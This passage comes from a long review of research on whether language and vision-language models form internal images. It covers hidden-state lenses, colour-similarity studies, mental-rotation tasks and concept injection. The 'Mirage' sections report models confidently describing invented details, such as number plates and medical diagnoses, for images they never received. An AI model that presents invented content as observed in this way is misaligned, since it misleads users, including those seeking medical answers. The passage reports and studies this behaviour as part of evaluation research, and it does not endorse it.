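so three blue bicycles would be some evidence that blue came from the hidden state. But suppose the generator shows bicycles from the side 95% of the time. Three side views would then occur about 86% of the time by default ($0.95^3$), so they would be no evidence that the model had imagined an angle. (These figures are invented.) Three seeds are enough to support the bicycle because the control pictures had none. For colour one would want many more seeds, and also pictures drawn from the plain word "bicycle" to measure the generator's habits.

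Braun and colleagues don't claim that the colour or the background comes from the hidden state. In their larger tests, the models that judged the pictures identified only the main subject and had instructions to ignore incidental background objects, so the scores don't measure whether the rest of the picture was right.

Two of their other tests go beyond naming an object. One used pairs of texts in which a verb settles what "it" refers to. For example, a text mentions a sandwich and a candle, and then a man either eats it or lights it. Show-o2 drew the right object from the hidden state at "it" for both texts in 16 of 20 pairs. SenseNova-U1 did so in 4 pairs, and BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 in none, though these models often answered questions about the same kind of text correctly. Evidently, the V-Lens can fail to draw the right object from that word even when the model can identify it.

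The other test concerned an implied property. In one story someone puts white bread in a toaster, and in its partner the bread stays in its bag. The picture generated from "bread" in the later question showed the right state in 52.5% of such stories for Show-o2 and 37.5% for HunyuanImage-3.0. The models thus did not reliably recover the property, even with a single object and no other colours to confuse it with.

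The researchers then trained the models to make these hidden states produce the right pictures. In Show-o2, correct pictures rose to 73.3%, and correct text answers rose from 36.3% to 49.6%, although the researchers didn't train it on the answers. When they copied the trained hidden states for the story's subject into the original Show-o2 on a second set of 56 stories, its correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. So the states that the V-Lens draws affect what the model writes. But training had changed those states, so the improved pictures aren't evidence of what the model represented beforehand.

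### From one object to a scene

These experiments recovered a bicycle, a bread roll, an orange, or a handful of words. That is enough to reject the idea that hidden states contain only the words being written, but it is much less detail than a room with a red ball, a walnut table and a woman in a grey raincoat.

To test whether a model is holding a scene in mind, a researcher could run the copying test with two descriptions that pair the same words differently. The researcher could ask the model to imagine a red ball beside a green mug in one run, and a green ball beside a red mug in the other. A list of active concepts would be the same for both, so only a method that recovers the pairs could tell them apart. With four objects and four colours there are $4! = 24$ possible arrangements, so a decoder that recovered all eight words but not the pairs would guess the right arrangement about 4%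 of the time. A researcher using the V-Lens could check whether the colours in the pictures swap when the colours in the description are swapped.

Success would show that the pairs are present in the hidden states at the copied words, but the model might still answer questions about the ball by looking back at the description. The researcher would let the model finish copying, then block attention to the description before asking what colour the ball is. If the model still answered "red", it must have kept the colour in the hidden states at the copied words, because the words are about a painting. Swapping red and green for the ball alone should then change its answers about the ball but not about the mug.

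If the prompt didn't state the ball's colour, this design could reveal at most a default, because the text would be the same in every run. To reveal more, the experiment would need the model to write its own sentence about the scene before copying the unrelated one. That sentence would be sampled afresh in each run and mention no colour. If branches of the same run then agreed on the ball's colour far more often than branches of different runs, and a good reader couldn't predict the colour from the model's sentence, the model would probably have been holding an unstated colour in mind.

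## Whether models trained on text represent how things look

A model trained only on text has never processed a picture, so anything it represents about appearance comes from what people have written. Even if it kept "red" linked to a ball while copying a sentence about a painting, with no mention of the ball, its hidden states might contain only the word's association with "tomato" and "fire engine", and nothing about how red looks.

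A model trained on text could represent appearance in at least three senses. It could store facts, such as that tomatoes are red. Its hidden states could reflect visual similarity, with "tomato" close to "red ball" because the two look alike. Or it could represent a particular shape and transform it, for example by laying a capital D on its flat side and identifying what the result resembles. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A list of objects and their colours contains facts about appearance but doesn't group objects by how they look, and a catalogue that does group them this way still provides no means of rotating a shape.

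A vivid description, however many adjectives it has, is evidence only that a model knows the facts used in it. To write that a red rubber ball rolls off a walnut table, a model needs to know that balls can be red, that tables can be walnut and that round things roll. It would write the same sentence whether or not its hidden states put red closer to orange than to blue, and it doesn't need to work out a new shape to do so.

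### How close red is to orange

Colour is a good test of whether models represent visual similarity, because researchers have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used CIELAB, a colour space that describes each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB match how different two colours look. The researchers placed 18 common colour words in this space, using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples. They also took the hidden states of older language models such as BERT for the same words in template sentences like "the skirt is red".

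If the hidden states follow visual similarity, the pairs of words they place closest should also be the pairs that look most alike. The researchers measured this with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{comparisons in the same order} - \text{comparisons in the opposite order}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the agreement came from broad groups. BERT placed "violet" near "purple" and "lavender" and far from "olive" and "black", but it didn't reliably get the order right within a group.

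Much simpler methods came close. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear around it, scored 0.23, higher than BERT's average of 0.19 over all layers. The best of three methods that only counted neighbouring words scored 0.17. In a second test, the researchers trained a linear map from the word vectors to the colour coordinates and subtracted its score on randomly reassigned colours. BERT reached 0.76, fastText 0.72 and the counting methods 0.70 to 0.72. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode colour markedly better than the simple methods, but the margin over fastText looks slight.

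The result shows that ordinary text contains some information about how similar colours look to one another. People write about orange and red in similar contexts, partly because orange and red things look similar, and a model can learn this without seeing either. Warm colours matched better than cool ones on average. Words that often appear in set phrases matched worse, which makes sense because phrases like "Black Friday" and "green card" provide very little information about how black and green look.

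### An instruction to "see"

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, used whole captions rather than single words. They gave text-only Qwen3 models the captions of 1,024 images from Wikipedia. Some prompts told the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, some told it to imagine hearing it, and some gave no such cue. The model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over those tokens and all layers to get one vector per caption. They ran the images through DINOv2, a vision encoder trained only on images.

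The numbers in the two sets of vectors mean different things, so the researchers compared neighbours instead. For each caption $i$, they found the $k$ captions with the closest vectors, $N_{\text{text}}(i)$, and the $k$ images closest to the matching image, $N_{\text{image}}(i)$. The alignment is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{text}}(i) \cap N_{\text{image}}(i)|}{k}$$

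In an invented example with five items and $k = 2$, the language model groups the items partly by kind, while the vision encoder groups them by shape and colour.

| Item | Closest in the language model | Closest in the vision encoder | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Lemon, banana | Red ball, tennis ball | 0 |
| Red ball | Tennis ball, tomato | Tomato, tennis ball | 1 |
| Tennis ball | Red ball, tomato | Red ball, lemon | 0.5 |
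| Banana | Lemon, tomato | Lemon, tennis ball | 0.5 |
| Lemon | Banana, tomato | Banana, tennis ball | 0.5 |

The alignment is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, but random neighbours would also score 0.5 on average because there are only four other items to choose from. With 1,024 captions and ten neighbours each, random neighbours would score about 0.01, so even a low score can be meaningful.

The cue to see raised the model's alignment with the vision encoder and lowered its alignment with an encoder trained on sounds, while the cue to hear did the opposite. The effect was stronger in larger models. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in a pouch of omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about rice, omelette and shrimp, and the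 neighbours were other plates of food.

The effect depended on the model writing something. In hidden states taken before it had written anything, adding a cue lowered the alignment. Alignment rose with the length of the text up to 256 tokens, then fell by 512, perhaps because the text drifted off the subject. "Describe" also worked better than "imagine", so telling a model to imagine doesn't seem to have a special effect.

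All this could be a matter of vocabulary. A model with the cue writes more words about appearance, and the hidden states at those words go into the average. Wang and colleagues ran several checks:

- They rewrote the text to remove words about the senses, and the alignment fell.
- They rewrote text about sights so that it described sounds, and the alignment moved from the vision encoder towards the audio encoder.
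- They added ten random visual words to each caption, and the alignment fell.
- They measured each layer separately, and the effect appeared throughout the network rather than only at the end, where the model selects its next word.

The results with random words show that the words have to suit the thing described, which rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any visual vocabulary would do. But the two rewriting checks suggest that the effect depends largely on the words. A model that knows an omelette pouch contains rice can write that down, and its hidden states then reflect the text it has written. To do this, the model needs to know facts about appearance and represent its own sentences reasonably well, which is less than the paper's title suggests.

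The cue also raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions about pictures that the model was given only as captions, from 64.8% to 67.1%, or 55 more correct answers out of 2,334. One caption described skaters on a frozen river, and the question was whether the artwork existed as a painting. With the cue, the model answered yes because it recalled that the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp had painted a winter landscape.

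Text-only models also do badly on some sensory tests. In a 2025 study by Xu and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, such models rated words on various properties. Their ratings matched people's least well for properties related to the senses and movement.

### Alignment while the text is being written

Wang, Isola and Cheung later examined how the alignment develops from token to token, in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026). They used Qwen3-14B with the cue to see, and a measure called centered kernel alignment. This measure compares all the similarities between captions with all the similarities between images, while the earlier one used only the nearest neighbours, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

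The hidden states scored 0.410 when averaged over the tokens the model wrote, and 0.184 when averaged over the prompt, which contained the whole caption. The average over all the generated tokens also scored higher than any single one of them. Combining the beginning, middle and end of a text worked better than using any one part, and combining three texts about the same caption worked better than using one. Different parts of the writing therefore seem to contribute different information about the scene.

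The text a model generates aligns better than its prompt, which favours the view that the model builds up detail while it writes. If the model had a complete picture once it had read the caption, the prompt should align about as well as the text that follows. The size of the gap is less certain, because the comparison used the last layer for both, and prompts align best in the middle layers. The hidden states at the prompt could also contain visual information that this measure misses.

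Qwen, however, often wrote something like "Let me recall what I know" in its texts, and the alignment rose sharply at that point. When the researchers inserted this phrase at the start of texts that wouldn't otherwise have had it, the alignment also jumped, before any words about the scene had appeared. The hidden states at the inserted words presumably drew on the caption and on what the model knew about its subject. So the model can assemble some information about how a thing looks slightly before writing it down, though that information would be a default.

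The measure summarises 1,024 captions at once, so it can't show whether a model has fixed a particular detail, such as the colour of a ball. The wording varied between runs, but the scores barely changed (by less than 0.01). If each run had fixed its own colours and materials, the measure would probably not have detected it.

The researchers also had one model process text that another had written. The rises and falls disappeared, and they conclude that the pattern depends on how a model processes its own output. But Qwen would compute the same hidden states if it merely read a text it had written earlier, so writing has no separate effect. The pattern depends on whether the text suits the network that processes it. Later parts of texts by a model called OLMo3 lowered the alignment in Qwen, possibly because they contradicted what Qwen had learned. For example, OLMo3 wrote that the Poolbeg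 power station, which is in Dublin, was in Canada. OLMo3's hidden states also aligned better on Qwen's texts than on its own. A large part of the alignment therefore comes from the quality of the text, whichever model wrote it.

### Faces drawn in code

A caption names the thing it describes, so a model can always start from the name. In *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude models text drawings of faces and animals that contained no names. The drawings were either ASCII art, which arranges ordinary characters into a picture, or SVG, which is code that lists shapes with their positions, sizes and colours.

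Researchers found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the "@" signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the small circles used as eyes in an SVG face. An "@" by itself didn't activate the feature. It was active only when enough of the head came before the eyes, such as a forehead and the sides of a face, or in SVG a large circle. A more recent Claude model had similar features for mouths, noses and other parts in drawings of a dog.

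The order of the code also mattered. Moving an eye to the top of the dog's code weakened the eye feature there, and a nose that came before the eyes activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after them. When they moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature became most active on the dog's red collar. Reordering code like this often leaves the picture almost unchanged, so a viewer would still see a nose. But the hidden states at a circle can't reflect shapes that come later in the text. The features follow the drawing as a sequence rather than the finished picture as a whole.

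The researchers then changed the features while the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new drawing in the style of a smiley face. The original mouth is a curve that starts at (30, 60), ends at (70, 60) and bends towards a control point at (50, 80). The height of its middle is

$$y_{\text{mid}} = \frac{60 + 2 \times 80 + 60}{4} = 70$$

Vertical coordinates in SVG increase downwards, so the middle of the mouth is 10 units lower than its ends, and the face smiles. A control point at 60 would give a straight line, and one at 40 would put the middle at 50, giving a frown. When the researchers suppressed a feature that normally makes the model write "smile", the new face frowned. When they suppressed it half as strongly, the mouth was straight. A feature for "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

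So a feature the researchers had found in ordinary sentences could change the numbers in a drawing in a sensible way. This is better evidence of a link between words and shapes than a description would be, because the model had to turn "smile" into a curve that bends the right way. But the shapes were very familiar, since training text contains many smileys in code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepts images, so it may have learned some of the link from pictures. Tarng and colleagues present the work as preliminary and leave open whether the model pictures and plans an image before drawing it.

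### Turning letters into objects

Testing whether a model can build a shape that is new to it requires instructions that produce an unfamiliar combination. Finke, Pinker and Farah devised a task of this kind for people in 1989. In one example, people imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the middle of the bottom, which makes a shape like an umbrella. Psychologists had argued that people can solve such problems only by inspecting a mental picture.

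McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave this task to language models. They used 12 of the original problems and wrote 48 new ones, with two to four steps each. One, which is unlikely to be in any training text, combines an S, a C, a line and a D into a computer mouse. They also tested 100 people, who heard recordings of the instructions and each solved 15 problems without drawing. Other people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer matched a picture of the intended result, and the researchers averaged these ratings with their own.

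| Who solved the problems | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step with an image generator | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

The three best models clearly beat the average person. McCarty and Morales say plain o3 did too, but its result (p = 0.0067) is above the threshold of 0.0028 that they set to allow for their 18 comparisons. Newer models may well score higher.

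The best scores for picturing new shapes are little evidence of what models can learn from text alone, because the top models all accept images. These were GPT-5, the o3 models and Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen 3, which is trained only on text, came last. Qwen 3 VL, the version that accepts images, scored higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The other open models, including the text-only gpt-oss-120b, also did worse than people. The models differ in size and training too, so the comparison can't show that images caused the higher scores.

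McCarty and Morales mainly want to know how the models do the task, which matters for the long dispute over whether human imagery works like pictures or like sentences. They consider three explanations: sentence-like reasoning with no visual training behind it, sentence-like reasoning that draws on training with images, and something like real pictures. They favour sentence-like reasoning, because the models process tokens and no pixels enter during the task. Two other results fit this view. o3 scored lower when it had to generate an actual picture at each step, though image generators are often bad at combining parts, so a good internal picture might still have helped. GPT-5's score depended strongly on how much reasoning it wrote first, falling from 3.35 at the highest setting to 2.97, 2.53 and 2.04 at the lowest.

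Written reasoning could do the job without anything picture-like. Put the straight edge of the D between (0, −1) and (0, 1) and the furthest point of its curve at (1, 0). A quarter turn to the left sends each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$:

$$(0,-1) \to (1,0), \qquad (0,1) \to (-1,0), \qquad (1,0) \to (0,1)$$

The straight edge now runs horizontally and the curve is above it, like a canopy. A model could write this out as coordinates, or note "flat side down, round side up", and then recall what has a dome on top and a hook underneath. Each step would be in the text, where the model can attend to it. GPT-5 did much worse than people at its lowest setting, so its hidden states alone don't seem to be enough for the harder problems.

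A model might also guess the answer from the parts, since a J looks like the handle of an umbrella whichever way the D is turned, and the answer is only a word or two. Pairs of problems that differ in one step would help test for this. If the D turns to the right instead, its round side faces down, and with a J underneath it looks more like a wine glass with a bent stem. A model that still answered "umbrella" would have been guessing. McCarty and Morales reply to a related worry, that the models had memorised solutions, by pointing out that most problems were new and that no model solved all the old ones. This is a good reply to the worry about memorising but a weaker one to the worry about guessing from parts.

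People gave some version of "I don't know" 54 times in 1,500 answers, and the models never did, so a confident answer from a model is little evidence that it has worked out the shape.

If the best models do build the shapes, they build an arrangement of a few strokes. McCarty and Morales mention that people may have separate abilities for imagining where things are and for imagining surfaces and colours. The letter task needs only the first ability, so someone could solve every problem without imagining the umbrella in any colour.

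### Asking a model how vivid its images are

Psychologists often measure mental imagery by asking people how vivid it is. *Internal World Models as Imagination Networks in Cognitive Agents* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compares how people and six Gemma and Llama models answered two such questionnaires. The researchers surveyed people in Florida and used existing data from people in Poland and London. One questionnaire has 32 items about scenes, such as a rainbow over a sunrise, each rated from 1 to 5. The other covers sights, sounds, smells and other sensations.

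Ranjan and Odegaard examined which ratings go together. People who picture one part of a scene vividly tend to picture its other parts vividly too, so their ratings form clusters, and in this study there were four to six. (In an earlier conference abstract, *Visual Imagination Networks in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025), all eight scenes had formed clusters in a sample of 1,776 people.) When the models rated each item in a separate conversation, five of the six produced a single cluster. They conclude that people and language models have different internal models of the world.

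The study's design may explain this better. In separate conversations, a model's rating of the rainbow couldn't depend on its rating of the sunrise. The two could vary together only because both prompts contained the same instructions, which described a personality and usually an ability to form images. A single shared cause would tend to produce one cluster. When the earlier questions and ratings stayed in the conversation, where the models could read them, four of the six models produced four or five clusters.

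The ratings depended heavily on the instructions. Total scores for the scenes can range from 32 to 160. The models averaged 43.2 when the prompt described a person who cannot form mental images, 107.8 when it described someone with typical imagery, and 141.3 when it described someone with extremely vivid images. With no description, they averaged 114.6.

A model's vividness rating is therefore another fluent report. The prompt specifies how vivid the images should be, and the model writes a number that fits, just as it would mention a black shirt if the story called for one. Ranjan and Odegaard note that the ratings follow the prompt. They didn't examine hidden states, so the model might represent a sunrise the same way whether it gives a rating of 1 or 5. They also mention earlier work in which models' judgements of colour similarity closely matched people's, and suggest that models can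 learn similarity from text much more easily than vividness.

The prompt might still change the model's hidden states as well as its ratings. Telling a model to "see" alters those states as it writes, and a prompt describing vivid imagery might do the same. A researcher could check whether prompts that raise the ratings also raise the model's alignment with a vision encoder or its score on the letter task. Without such a link, the ratings measure how well a model plays its assigned role. The link can't be assumed in people either. In McCarty and Morales's study, people with higher vividness scores did no better at the letter task, and the one participant with the lowest possible vividness score had the fifth-best result of the hundred.

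## Descriptions of pictures that are present and pictures that are absent

A description of a photograph is much easier to check than a description of an imagined scene. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of the room after the ball has come to rest and asks a vision-language model to describe it. The ball in the photograph has a definite colour, so a description that calls it red is either right or wrong. Researchers can also withhold the photograph and see what the model writes.

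### From the picture to the words

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, outline the standard design of these models. A photograph influences the description in three steps:

1. The image encoder computes a vector for each small patch of the photograph.
2. A learned projection converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside words. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model that researchers often study, gets 576 of them per image, and Google's Gemma-3-27B gets 256.
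3. The language layers process the image vectors together with the user's request and produce the description word by word, as they would any other text.

Some information about the picture moves early on to the words of the request, such as "describe the image". Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that the hidden states at these words store information about the picture as a whole.

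The model can lose the ball's colour at any of these steps. The encoder may blur a small ball into the carpet, the projection may drop its colour, or later words may attend to the wrong patches. The colour may also reach the last layers, but the model may give a higher probability to a word that usually appears in such sentences. In each case the model still has to continue "A person has knocked over a", and the language layers can supply a colour from the words so far and the rest of the picture. That colour is a default or an on-demand detail, but to the reader it looks exactly like one taken from the photograph.

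### Describing a picture that isn't there

In the extreme case, a model is asked about a picture it was never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about pictures, sent as text only. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described such details 90% to 100% of the time.

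The rates count every answer that, in GPT-5's judgment, neither mentioned a missing image nor showed uncertainty. They come from tests through the developer interface. In ordinary chat apps, models pointed out the missing image more often, unless the message said there was an attachment.

The invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and reported a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

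Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that the prompt said were attached but were not, with 200 runs for each of five kinds of image. The diagnoses varied from run to run. Healthy results were among the most common single answers, but diseases, including melanoma and heart attacks, were more common overall. Since the text of each request was the same in all 200 runs, the hidden states cannot have represented a different skin mole in each run before the model began to write its reasoning or answer.

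### How much accuracy survives without pictures

Models also answered many benchmark questions correctly without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Without images, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks. Part of this is luck. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images could keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

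The researchers also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows those counts as percentages and lists accuracy with images first. Guessing would give 20% to 25%.

| Model | MicroVQA (microscope images) | MedXpertQA (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 76.0% → 47.9% |
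| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 68.0% → 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

All nine scores without images are clearly above chance. But the paper also claims that models always scored more without images than the images added, and two of these results contradict that. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added about 37 points to 32 on MicroVQA and 40 points to 38 on MedXpertQA. (The counts may come from a separate run.)

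Models can score this well without images because the questions contain clues. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the instructions named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns in those datasets. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

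GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. The researchers suggest that a model works differently when it proceeds as if it had an image. Perhaps inventing a description helps, much as text-only models represented a dish better after writing about how it looked. But the prompt that asked for a guess also asked for reasons, so the difference in wording could matter too.

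None of this shows that models ignore the pictures they are given. Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that, and one of their results is good evidence that models use pictures. They removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With images, the models answered 67% to 73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, but only 15% to 23% of the remaining MicroVQA questions, about what guessing would give.

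The style of a description is very weak evidence that the model had a picture. The researchers noticed no differences between the visual descriptions models wrote with and without images, though they didn't test this with blind judges. Suppose a model always gives a confident description when it has a picture and does so 60% of the time when it has none. A confident description is then only about 1.7 times (1 / 0.6) as likely with a picture as without one. If the model gives confident descriptions 95% of the time without a picture, the ratio is about 1.05.

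The content of a description can be much stronger evidence than its fluency that the model used the picture. When a model correctly mentions a red ball beside a brass umbrella stand in a photograph, and the user's message hinted at neither, the model almost certainly got those details from the photograph.

### Whether a model used the picture it had

It is harder to tell whether a model used a picture when it had one. Some errors are evidence that it did not. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep their answer to a classic visual illusion after researchers have altered the picture, which suggests that they are recalling the usual answer. But a model can also answer correctly without using the picture, and then the output contains no error to reveal this.

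Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the hidden states. Because nobody can observe directly whether an answer came from the picture, they used a stand-in. They asked each question with and without the image and labelled the answer given with the image:

- It counted as a mirage if both answers reached the same conclusion in similar words (a similarity above 0.7, based on word counts).
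- It counted as grounded if, without the image, the model said that it couldn't answer or was unsure.
- They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous.

They then reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage and the other to a grounded answer about the same image. The pairs keep the picture and the meaning of the question constant, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, where chance is 50%. The text reader is a simple classifier based on the words of the response.

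| Model and benchmark | Text reader | Probe, run with the image | Probe, difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, X-rays and scans (VQA-RAD) | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, X-rays and scans (VQA-RAD) | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
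| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks. That probe compares the hidden states from the runs with and without the image, and an answer is labeled as grounded only if the model says something like "I can't see an image" when it has no image. A probe that detects this refusal would therefore score very well without showing how the model used the picture.

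The middle column is better evidence because it uses only the run with the image. The probe beat the text reader in all six cases, though by only 1 to 3 points in two of them. Each test contained at most 100 responses. The text reader was also weak, and in Kirin's study a stronger reader closed a similar gap. These probes mostly read hidden states at the words of the finished answer, so they don't show that the model had determined any of the answer's content before it began to write.

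A deeper problem is that the label "mirage" can apply even when the model used the image. Suppose an X-ray shows no pneumonia, and the model says so both with and without the image. When it had the image, it may have examined the lungs carefully and reached the same conclusion it would otherwise have guessed.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two different things happen in mirages. With "textual biases", the model answers from clues in the question. With "spurious images", it builds a false picture in its hidden states and answers from that. The second possibility matters here, because it would be a detailed scene that exists before the description. To support the distinction, they measured how much the question's text helps Ovis2.5-2B to find the correct answer $a^*$:

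$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{"What is the answer?"})$$

On MMMU-Pro the average was 1.20, meaning the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, meaning the question made the right answer about a third less likely. Because text helps so little on VQA-RAD and the probes work best there, the researchers propose that its mirages come mostly from spurious images. This doesn't follow, because a model can answer "yes" from habit without any false picture, even if the habit often leads to the wrong answer. The researchers call the idea a hypothesis and didn't change any hidden states to test it, so nobody has yet found a spurious image inside a model.

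### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Models can also represent more of a picture than their answers show. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with a direct readout of their own image encoders. The tasks, such as estimating depth or deciding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point in another picture, required close attention to the image but little language. The full models did much worse than their encoders, with accuracy close to chance.

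Fu and colleagues found that probes on the image positions did about as well at every layer of the language model as probes on the encoder, which suggests that the language layers don't destroy the information. Tuning the prompt helped only a little, and the models' multiple-choice answers resembled those they gave without seeing the image. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the language model's limited ability to interpret the image vectors.

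Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same kind of gap in attention. The deeper layers often attended to the right part of the picture even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting those regions raised accuracy in models from four families, including Gemma and Qwen.

A small forum study from July 2026, *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B by asking whether each picture contained a particular object, such as a lamp. The model said yes for all 39 pictures where the object was absent and for every picture where it was present, so its answers gave no information about whether the object was there.

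The author then applied the Jacobian lens to the image positions. This lens ranks words by how strongly a hidden state tends to make a model write them. Out of 32,000 words, those for objects in the picture had a median rank of 16. Words for absent objects had a median rank of 111 if they appeared in the question and 430 if they didn't. The question came before the picture, so its words could affect the image positions. A simpler lens gave a similar separation.

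Asked which of two objects was in the picture, LLaVA chose correctly in 38 of 39 cases with the options in one order and 37 of 39 with the order reversed. The information was therefore present, and the model could use it for one kind of question. The paper's claim that the hidden states seem to register the lamp's absence is a bit too strong, because they may contain a weak signal for a lamp rather than a representation of its absence. A weaker signal for "lamp" than for "dog" is enough to choose between them, but answering "yes" or "no" requires some standard for how strong a signal has to be.

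The study's edits to the hidden states show how the language layers fill in details. Replacing "dog" with "cat" turned the description of a Dalmatian into one of a cat with black and white spots. Replacing "car" with "plane" produced a description of a plane in the sky, although the photograph showed a car park. The edit had not added a sky, and the model apparently supplied it because planes usually appear in one. These are only a few examples from one old model.

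### Telling an injected object from a seen one

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested whether six vision-language models could tell a concept injected into their hidden states from the objects in an image. They added a vector for a concept, such as an aeroplane, to the hidden states, as Lindsey had done with text-only prompts. They told the model in the prompt that an experimenter might inject a "thought", separate from the image, and asked it to name the main object in the image, say whether there was an injected thought, and name that thought.

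Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts more often than the controls could explain. When shown a plain grey image, it correctly named the concept and attributed it to a thought rather than to the image in 35% of trials. When given the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept in 3% of trials. When nothing was injected, it almost never reported an injection.

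Even Gemma often confused the two sources. It reported the concept as visible in 23% of trials with the grey image, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When the image showed another object, it correctly named the concept as a thought in only 3% of trials. When the prompt omitted the statement that thoughts were separate from the image, Gemma reported the concept as visible in 65% of trials.

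When the vector injected at the image positions was made from pictures of the object, Gemma reported seeing the object in up to 62% of trials and never named it as a thought. This worked from layer 5 to layer 21 but not at layer 29 or later. In another test, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced a picture's hidden states with those of a grey image, starting at different layers. Starting by layer 15 made Gemma respond as if the picture had always been grey, while starting at layer 25 or later didn't. Together, these results suggest that the information Gemma needs from the image moves to the word positions between roughly layers 15 and 25 of 62.

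The same injections changed ordinary descriptions. The researchers asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts. An injection at the image positions made 87% of the captions mention an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with none before. When the researchers asked directly whether the object was there, Gemma said yes in at most 19% of cases, compared with 7% without an injection, and unrelated injections had a similar effect. LLaVA's errors in the forum study appeared in yes-or-no answers, while Gemma's appeared mainly in free descriptions, so a researcher who uses only one format could miss either kind of error.

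These rates are for artificial changes, and the study doesn't show that invented objects normally arise this way. It does show that an object in a description can come from hidden states at the image positions even if it wasn't in the image.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also ran a version of the copying test with pictures. Gemma wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the object in the image, while the prompt told it either to imagine a different object or not to think about that object. For 95% to 99% of concepts, the hidden states in later layers pointed more strongly towards the other object when Gemma was told to imagine it than when it was told not to think about it. With vectors made from pictures, the figure was 85% to 93%.

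The vectors made from pictures and from words become more alike in later layers. At layer 13, the word vector closest to an object's picture vector belonged to the same object in 4% of cases, and at layer 53 in 67%. By the layers where imagining had an effect, the picture vector may largely represent the object's name or category, so the result doesn't establish that the model forms something like a visual image of the absent object. The test also doesn't show whether an imagined ball had a colour.

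### Invented details in long descriptions

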